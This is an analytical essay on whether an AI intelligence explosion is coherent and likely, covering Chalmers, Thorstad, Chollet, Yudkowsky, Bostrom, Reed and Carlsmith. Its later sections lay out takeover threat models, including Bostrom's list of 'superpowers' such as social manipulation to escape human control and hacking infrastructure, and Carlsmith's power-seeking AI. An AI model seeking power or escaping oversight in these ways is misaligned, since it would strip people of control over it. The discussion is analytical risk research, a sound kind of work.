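If both are true, *G* will explode and *H* will explode with it, unless something such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents this. Chalmers suggests programming ability as *G* and some specific reasoning ability as *H*.

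In symbols, let *G*(*a*) be system *a*'s level of the ability, and let *G*′(*a*) be the highest level in any system that *a* can create. The proportionality requirement is

$$\text{if } G(a) > G(b), \text{ then } \frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

Suppose people have a *G* of 1 and the best machine they can build has a *G* of 2. That machine has twice as much *G* as people, so the best machine it can build has at least twice as much *G* as the one people built, or at least 4. By the same reasoning, the next has at least 8. At this rate, a hundredfold increase takes seven generations. If each generation gained only 10 percent, it would take 49.

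Chalmers points out that the first premise requires *G* to amplify itself only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond people, not forever. The premise also has to hold only within one type of system, such as systems with a particular architecture. In principle, an intelligence explosion could even start with a system that is well below the human level overall but good at improving itself, so nobody would have to decide whether that system was smarter than a person.

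The second premise covers very different cases. In this table, *G* doubles with each generation, and the other rows show four ways *H* might respond.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| *H* follows strongly | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| *H* follows weakly | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| *H* approaches a ceiling | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.999 |
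| *H* does not follow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weak case satisfies Chalmers's premise, because *H* can reach any level if *G* rises far enough. But *H* would take 99 generations to reach 100, and by then *G* would have grown by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁹, so it would be odd to call this an explosion in *H*. In Chalmers's own illustration, a thousandfold increase in *G* produces a hundredfold increase in *H*, which would take only ten generations if *G* doubled each time. When *H* approaches a ceiling, it rises every time *G* does but never reaches 2, so the premise is false even though the two abilities are perfectly correlated in rank.

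Chalmers adds that a system with a high *G* doesn't need a high *H* itself, as long as it can create systems that have one. In his example, good designers may be no happier than bad ones, but they might be better at designing happy systems. This greatly weakens any objection based on multiple intelligences. Even if Howard Gardner is right that musical and logical ability are independent in people, an engineer with no musical ability can still help build a machine that composes.

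### Measuring one ability

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter wrote that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. He mostly agreed with Chalmers's argument, but complained that it doesn't tell us what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like. To outsiders, its activity might look like random noise. If everything inside sped up equally, its members might not notice any change either, and Hutter asked whether an explosion that nobody experiences has happened at all.

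The complaint that the argument predicts little is fair, but it doesn't show that an explosion is incoherent. Chalmers replied that even an explosion confined to a virtual world would probably have effects outside it. People could also choose an observable *H*, such as the number of theorems machines prove in a day.

Having such an *H* also helps with the problem that growth can look explosive on one scale and not on another, which Hutter illustrates with chess. Suppose a program's skill rises steadily toward 1, which is perfect play, without any explosion. If someone measures the same program by 1/(1 − skill), its score is 10 when its skill is 0.9, 100 when its skill is 0.99, and infinite at perfect play. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion in intelligence. Conversely, Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument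 succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgments.

The same trick can create a self-amplifying *G*. If successive machines have design skills of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2, their scores on the scale 1/(2 − skill) are 1, 2, 4 and so on, which satisfies the first premise. But changing the scale doesn't change how many theorems the machines prove. If *H* is the number they prove in a day, and it levels off as their skill approaches 2, the second premise fails on any scale for *G*. The claim that *H* will explode therefore has a definite meaning when *H* has its own units.

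Speed can also be measured in its own units. Chalmers describes an old argument in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work and human-level machines take over the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the machines now think twice as fast, and the next six months. These periods add up to four years, so without physical limits the machines' speed would become infinite within that time. This argument needs no measure of intelligence, but its conclusion is only about speed, and Walsh observed that a dog that thought faster would still never beat a decent human chess player.

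### Doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument but disputes the claims about growth. He notes that the argument for an intelligence explosion might work without the concept. But his objections apply equally to Chalmers's *G*, because the proportionality requirement remains.

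Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Better researchers can catch more fish, but the remaining fish are still harder to catch. If improving AI works this way, a designer with twice the ability may not produce twice the improvement. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion allow for diminishing returns, so the question is how fast they diminish. He also expects bottlenecks to slow the process.

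Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for proportionality weak. Chalmers had argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the early days of computing can't show that progress would continue at the same rate for many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so we can't infer much about intelligence from the example. Chalmers could restate the example purely in terms of design ability, but it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design other machines at all, or that the gap between Turing and the average person was small.

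These objections leave the proportionality requirement with little support, although they don't show that it is false. Chalmers himself said that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

Thorstad also argues that abilities depend only weakly on computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This resembles the row in the table where *H* gains one point each time *G* doubles. But whether a gain is linear depends on the units used to measure it. In chess, every 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds.

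The measurement problem returns when someone claims that intelligence has grown by a huge factor. Thorstad calculates that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, then computers became about 33 million times more intelligent over that period. Thorstad reasonably asks what "intelligent" means here, and why a machine that is more intelligent in this sense should be proportionately better at designing machines.

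### Betterness, teaching and tools

The economist Robin Hanson ridiculed the idea of an intelligence explosion in "The Betterness Explosion", a blog post that *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* dates to June 21, 2011. Hanson imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including betterness theory, and soon rules the world. This sounds silly because "better" mostly reflects what people want, and nobody expects one theory to improve hair, jokes and armies. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same kind of word. He also thinks minds, like cities, have so many interdependent parts that they are best improved gradually.

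The parody works against anyone who treats intelligence as one substance that a single discovery could multiply. It is less effective against an explosion in design ability, because software engineering is a fairly definite skill that people use to build AI systems, while a better cup of tea and a better car have almost nothing in common.

Scott Alexander gave a more general answer in 2023. He argued that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that other concepts do. Strength, for example, covers many abilities, such as grip and lifting, which tend to go together in people. "Stronger" makes sense even though nobody has an official formula for strength. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that intelligence would produce an explosion. Strength is a coherent concept too, but strong people aren't especially good at making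 other people strong.

Luke Muehlhauser and his coauthors, who also defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, define intelligence as efficient optimization across domains. This definition is more precise than the everyday word because it concerns how well a system achieves its goals for the resources it uses, but it doesn't specify how much weight each domain should get.

Chalmers heard another parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If people could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teaching is a specific ability, so the problem can't be that the word "teaching" is too vague. The parody more likely fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and because human brains limit how good teachers can get.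 Chalmers thinks designing AI may differ in both respects, but that the comparison is worth taking seriously.

Hanson himself had described an explosion that doesn't depend on general intelligence. In posts from 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help its staff improve other tools, which help improve the first ones. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson compared this plan with that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed a similar program of self-improving computer tools in 1962. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry.

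Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and that this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Neither argument requires a scale of intelligence.

### Which explosions remain possible

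The objection succeeds against claims that intelligence will grow by some factor when those claims don't specify a measure. Thorstad quotes two advocates of the idea of an intelligence explosion, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set a minimum target of general intelligence "2–3 orders of magnitude greater than the human level". Without a measure, nobody can tell whether a machine has reached this target. The objection also exposes the gap in Good's argument, since a machine that is a better designer than people might still be unable to improve on itself.

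An intelligence explosion across many abilities is a coherent idea even if people disagree about how to weight those abilities. If every ability at least doubles with each generation, any weighted average of them also at least doubles, provided the units and weights stay fixed. The claim that every ability doubles is much stronger than Chalmers's, which requires only one self-amplifying ability and at least one other that increases with it.

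AI researchers have also considered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in those systems will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In three surveys since 2016, the typical respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct. Measuring the pace of technological progress is difficult too, but it doesn't require ranking all minds.

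A critic of this version has to show that AI won't improve enough at research to keep the loop going, or that progress in research won't carry over to the abilities in question. Kevin Kelly's argument about slow experiments is one such objection.

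## How uneven abilities would slow or narrow self-improvement

Even if the idea of an intelligence explosion is coherent, one might not happen, or might happen in only a few abilities. Critics have argued both that self-improvement would be slow and that it would be narrow. It would be slow if it needed some input, such as experiments, that AI could not speed up, and narrow if AI systems became much better at designing AI systems but hardly better at anything else.

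### Bodies, upbringing and civilization

In his 2017 essay, François Chollet argued that intelligence comes from a system that includes a brain, a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve little, much as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have stayed a patent clerk.

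Yudkowsky answered these points in his reply for MIRI. He expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, since they can learn to fly airplanes. Human children have nearly always grown up among other people, he argued, so evolution never had to produce a mind that could develop without them, and the lack of such a mind doesn't show that engineers couldn't build one. No human brain is 100 times larger than the rest or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from the careers of the cleverest people about a machine that is. He added that Chollet's reasoning would also prove that humans can't walk on the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees have failed to build rockets.

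These answers mostly show that Chollet's evidence is weak. Yudkowsky's example of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, also counts against Chollet's conclusion. No person could reinvent the strategy of Go alone and then beat the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did it in three days by playing against itself. Still, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play as many practice games as needed. Nobody has an equally good simulator for running a company or treating the sick.

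Chollet also argued that no single AI will design a better AI, because no single person can, and the job takes a civilization of countless people, books and computers. Yudkowsky replied that people combine their efforts badly. His example was Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, who once beat thousands of opponents coordinating online under four chess masters. That is a good reason to doubt that replacing a thousand researchers takes as much computing as a thousand brains. It doesn't show that one mind could replace a civilization, because Kasparov had learned from what other people already knew about chess.

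### Steady progress from growing inputs

Chollet's best evidence is the history of science. Science already improves itself, because it produces computers and other tools that speed up research. Yet he says in the interview that science uses exponentially more resources to make progress at a steady rate. He cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The ratings stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine. Like Thorstad, Chollet thinks this is because the easy discoveries come first. Later researchers have to coordinate with more colleagues, buy more expensive equipment and learn more before they can contribute. He expects self-improving AI to face the same kind of obstacles, though he calls this an intuition and not a proof.

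In the essay he went further and denied that any complex real-world system can keep growing in proportion to its own size. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time because people usually found a way around shortages. This refutes the general claim but doesn't settle the case of science, where Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear. He blames bureaucracy and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch. At least the second problem needn't apply to AI, because developers can copy software.

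Even if Chollet is right about science, steady progress can be fast. Suppose that each doubling of research effort produces one unit of progress. If effort doubles every 20 years, science advances one unit every 20 years. If AI made effort double every year, progress would still be steady but 20 times faster, and a decade would bring as much as two centuries did before. Chollet's pattern is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that progress would keep accelerating than to doubt that AI could speed it up enormously.

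### Experiments and calendar time

Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In an essay on his blog, The Technium, he argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything written about them and thinking hard. Experiments on living things can't go faster than the organisms' own biology, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, and people have to test them against the real thing at its own pace. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly but denies that the results will be instant.

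He is right, but this affects some fields far more than others. If a drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in trials, then infinitely fast thinking would save only two years. If a software project takes ten weeks and only one is spent waiting for test results, infinitely fast thinking would make it ten times quicker.

AI research is somewhere in between. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, a claim Yudkowsky called startling. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have access only to computers, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. If experiments took as long as before, a fiftyfold speedup would require that researchers now spend only about 2 percent of their time waiting for results, which seems too low. Yudkowsky answers that the faster researchers would choose smaller experiments that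 finish sooner. More chips and better software can also shorten an AI experiment, whereas little can speed up a living cell. An AI might therefore improve quickly at AI research but slowly at medicine.

### When improvement gets harder

Nick Bostrom put the speed of self-improvement into an equation in *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* increases. *O* is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If the system adds to the effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

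Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities, but still finds the equation useful. He points out that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities that go into self-improvement, not the ability in "virtually all domains" that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. A very uneven set of abilities therefore wouldn't prevent one.

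A different obstacle is that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, for example because the easy improvements come first. Benthall's model is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

where each *α* is how fast effort or recalcitrance rises with intelligence, and each *β* is the part that doesn't depend on it. Once *I* is large, the *β* terms hardly matter, and the rate approaches the constant *α*ₒ/*α*ᵣ. Growth is then linear.

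This result depends on recalcitrance rising in exact proportion. In the table, a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and the effort always equals its intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence at time 5 | Intelligence at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (*R* = 1) | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 12 | 36 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 6 | 11 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | 3.3 | 4.6 |

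Growth in the second row is far from exponential but still speeds up, while growth in the last row slows down. Benthall himself says the possibility of rising recalcitrance is not decisive, and he looks for a specific task to test it on.

Benthall chooses prediction, because most of the abilities involved depend on it. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or using better data. Accuracy can't exceed perfection, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. He rules out better starting assumptions by definition, since anything a system learns from evidence counts as using data. That leaves hardware and data, which a system can't get just by rewriting its own code.

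This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion in a program working alone on a fixed computer. It is weaker against one at an AI company, which keeps buying chips and collecting data while its models help with the research. The company's growth then depends on how quickly it can get more chips and data.

### What a bottleneck costs

If one input to research grows much faster than another, the effect on progress depends on how well the first can replace the second. Suppose that progress depends equally on thinking and experiments, which both start at 1. AI then multiplies the thinking to *x* while experiments stay at 1. The family of averages that Fourati used for combining test scores gives the rate of progress as

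$$\left(\frac{x^{\,p} + 1}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

where a lower *p* means that the two inputs are harder to substitute for each other.

| Thinking | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 32 | 266 |

If experiments don't increase, even infinite thinking would only double the rate of progress under the harmonic mean. With an exponent of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in thinking would make progress 266 times faster. Yudkowsky's guess of a fiftyfold gain is a little above the geometric mean. Chollet expects a new bottleneck whenever part of a system improves, a view closer to the harmonic mean.

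A bottleneck also makes it valuable to improve whatever is scarce. In the harmonic case, once thinking has reached 1,000, another thousandfold increase would add almost nothing, but doubling the experiments would almost double progress. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to notice this and work on the bottleneck. That seems right, but some bottlenecks are much easier to relieve than others. Software that gets more experiments out of each chip could be ready in weeks, while a new chip factory takes years.

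### The Goodhart Singularity

A newer argument holds that self-improvement would be narrow. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every domain would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in an isolated data center to keep raising its test scores without becoming much better at most work outside.

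Reed starts from the claim that AI models get good at what they can practice. Programmers have left vast amounts of code on the internet, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Nobody has published a record of every step in negotiating with an armed group, for instance. Training a model on descriptions and advice is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed argues that methods that learn from less data won't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

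He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either, because researchers in a data center couldn't tell whether success in the simulation was real. Even in programming, he writes, project maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Other tasks depend on what customers, voters or rivals want, and some of that information doesn't exist until those people have to choose.

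*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports Reed's emphasis on data. Patel and Han trained small models using each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. But the better data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it more carefully, which automated researchers could do without running a business or negotiating with anyone.

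Reed's argument is weakest where he answers the objection that a machine could learn each job after it left the data center, as people do. He doubts that developers could perfect such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Yet Demis Hassabis's examples of chess and airliners suggest that human learning extends well beyond the problems that shaped it. It is uncertain whether AI developers can build a machine that learns that broadly, and the models that Epoch AI tested in the summer of 2026 still struggled to learn a board game from repeated attempts.

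Reed expects superintelligence to arrive through wide use in the economy, or through AI companies that rebuild parts of the economy themselves. Both take time and money. His isolated data center is an extreme case, since AI companies already have customers, but they still have to persuade those customers to share their data.

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check, and on open-ended ones. AI can still improve at open-ended tasks while this gap grows. If scores on verifiable tasks rose from 50 to 90 while scores on open-ended tasks rose from 30 to 50, the gap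 would double from 20 to 40 points.

### What OpenAI's loss record shows

The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text they have not seen, before they receive any further training. Researchers call this measure pretraining loss or log-perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

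where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent.

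*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An early stage of self-improvement might look like this, but the acceleration could have other causes. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts that it is one.

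A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in how fast ability grows. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from a Swedish news site, reports that two broader capability indices, one of them Epoch's, did not show the same break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from longer outputs.

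The record does count against the idea that developers have to build every ability separately. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured loss only on its own code, yet the improvements in loss came with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. That range is wider than Reed's account suggests. But a computer can check whether many proofs are correct and whether most break-ins succeeded, so we can infer little from these advances about open-ended work.

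Loss is an average, so it can't show how evenly a model has improved. If a test set were half code and half legal text, with a loss of 0.9 on each, a fall in the average to 0.75 could mean 0.75 on both, or 0.6 on code and no change on law. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but not knowing what they will be. To find out whether they include negotiation or biology, researchers would have to test for those abilities directly.

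Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz sees little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Capabilities can therefore improve rapidly while loss stays flat.

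Reinforcement learning may also produce narrower progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a speedup in four measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared. It found none in WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks set up this way. If so, the gains did not fully carry over even from one kind of programming to another.

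## The reply that danger needs only some abilities

One reply to Kevin Kelly is that a system can be dangerous if it is far enough ahead in the abilities that bring power or allow harm on a large scale, however bad it is at everything else. For example, a machine that wrote poor novels and miscounted objects might still be able to shut down power grids. This reply requires neither a single scale of intelligence nor dominance, in which a machine is at least as good as people at everything.

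### Six abilities that bring power

Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence in terms of ability in virtually all domains, but he uses a much shorter list to work out what such a machine could do to the world. In *Superintelligence*, he writes that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, because it might only be a set of special-purpose programs for solving IQ tests. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarizes them.

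| Ability | What it involves | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Any of the other abilities |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Success at distant goals despite clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, escape from human control, influence over governments |
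| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that people pay for | Money for hardware, services and influence |

Bostrom calls these "superpowers." According to *Superintelligence 8*, a machine has one only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. A machine that hacked better than any single person would not qualify if the world's security experts could stop it by working together.

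A machine might not need all six abilities at the start. Bostrom argues that one with the first ability could give itself the other five, and that a good enough strategist could get human programmers to improve it. His argument, like Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion, works only if progress in one ability carries over to the others. Reed's doubts about missing data also apply, since a machine might be excellent at AI research and still have no good way to practice manipulating governments.

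### Thresholds instead of a ranking

The reply is easier to compare with dominance when written as a condition. Let *S* be the set of strategically relevant abilities, *x* a machine's level in each, and *t* the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. If danger requires all the abilities in the set, the condition is

$$x_i \ge t_i \ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

If one is enough, it is

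$$x_i \ge t_i \ \text{ for at least one } i \text{ in } S$$

Suppose that only hacking and planning are strategically relevant, and that each becomes dangerous at 80.

| | Hacking | Planning | Reading pictures | Music | Dominates the person | Dangerous if both are needed | Dangerous if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 | – | No | No |
| Machine A | 95 | 85 | 40 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
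| Machine B | 95 | 30 | 40 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Machine C | 55 | 55 | 95 | 65 | Yes | No | No |

Dominance is neither necessary for danger nor enough for it. Machine A is dangerous on either version, although people are much better at reading pictures and music. Machine C beats the person at everything but is harmless, because it is only slightly ahead.

As with dominance, this reply doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of hacking equal one point of music. Someone still has to choose the list of abilities and their thresholds, but this is less arbitrary than choosing weights for overall intelligence, because whether a given level of hacking skill is enough to shut down a power grid is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer in advance.

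The two versions can give very different forecasts. If each of Bostrom's six abilities has an independent 10 percent chance of passing its threshold by some date, the chance that at least one does is 47 percent, and the chance that all six do is one in a million. If they always pass together, both chances are 10 percent. The positive correlations between AI models' benchmark scores therefore bring the two forecasts closer.

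In practice, some combinations of abilities are probably dangerous and others are not. Stuart Russell mentions an argument he has heard against worrying about superhuman AI, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He thinks it hardly merits refutation. The argument fails because arithmetic on its own brings very little power.

### Chimpanzees and sisters

In an article based on his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell grants that a machine might surpass people in every relevant dimension, but he says the answer to Kelly doesn't need such a strong assumption. Chimpanzees' apparent advantage in short-term memory is "cold comfort" to them, because they survive only as long as people allow it. If people kept a few advantages over machines, those might protect them no better.

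The example refutes the inference from "people are still better at something" to "people are safe", but it is weaker evidence that a more intelligent species will control a less intelligent one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a similar objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

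One answer is that human power came from particular abilities, such as language and the ability to build on what earlier generations learned. A commenter in the reading group asked whether humans gained their power from better storage and communication of knowledge rather than from general intelligence. If so, the elephant is not a counterexample to the claim that strategically relevant abilities bring power, but it is a reason for caution about inferring power from a large gain in intelligence as such.

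Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the multidimensionality objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that two sisters may be hard to compare if each is better at one thing, but they say it becomes silly to insist that the sisters are equal if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand. They add that forecasting AI's practical impact doesn't require assigning intelligence levels to ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies.

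They are right about the last point, and it helps their case more than the number of abilities does. That number, like Bostrom's "virtually all" domains, depends on how finely someone divides abilities. A sister who knows two thousand card tricks is not obviously more powerful than one who knows only how to run an army.

### Advanced, planning and strategically aware

Carlsmith gives the most careful definition of a system that could threaten people without surpassing them at everything. He focuses on systems with three properties:

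- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

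AlphaGo plans, but it doesn't qualify because its model of the world is limited to a Go board. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either if it doesn't choose its output to promote an objective of its own. A strategically aware system could answer questions such as "What would happen if I had more computing power?" about as well as people can.

This definition combines the two versions of the condition. A system needs superhuman ability at only some of the tasks that bring power, but it also needs both planning and awareness, at roughly the human level. Carlsmith says that it need not outperform people in every strategically relevant domain, and that this distinguishes it from Bostrom's superintelligence. It also does not have to be one program, since many smaller systems working together could count.

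He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, but observes that the quality of a house does too, and people can still prefer a mansion to a shack. Anyone who dislikes the word "intelligent" can replace it with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, because little in the argument depends on the word.

Carlsmith admits that the definition also covers some systems that would pose little threat, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. In 2021 he put the chance that such systems would be feasible and affordable by 2070 at about 65 percent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then at about 5 percent. He raised the second estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. On the 2021 figures, the chance of catastrophe is about 8 percent even if the systems are feasible and affordable, so most of his doubt is about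 what would happen after people learned how to build them.

The shorter list avoids another problem with requiring excellence in virtually all domains. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a superintelligence would also have to excel at ethics, and might therefore realize that it should not destroy humanity for some trivial goal. Häggström replies that a machine built to make paperclips would judge any change of goal by how many paperclips the change would produce, so it would usually keep its original goal. Whether or not he is right, Müller and Cannon's argument hardly applies to a machine that is superhuman at hacking and planning but has no particular talent for ethics.

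### A person with a savant system

A savant system, which excels in only a few domains, may lack the planning and awareness in Carlsmith's definition. John Sotos, a physician and retired Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that such a system could still be dangerous because a person could supply what it lacks.

If the person who scored 50 in mathematics and 90 in reading pictures works with the machine that scored 95 and 60, and each does what they are better at, the pair scores 95 and 90. The pair dominates the person, even though the machine alone doesn't. A jagged profile therefore protects people much less than it seems to, at least if the person using the machine can tell when to trust it.

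Sotos distinguishes a "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and speech. He argues that the danger comes mainly from the peripheral systems. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed a million people in two years, which he couldn't have done without the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos worries most about biotechnology, because savant software could let many more people misuse it.

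He supports this with a formula. If *N* people are able to end civilization, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, then the median time that civilization survives is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance would shorten the median by only 28 days. Sotos concludes that superintelligence is a secondary concern, and possibly a superfluous one.

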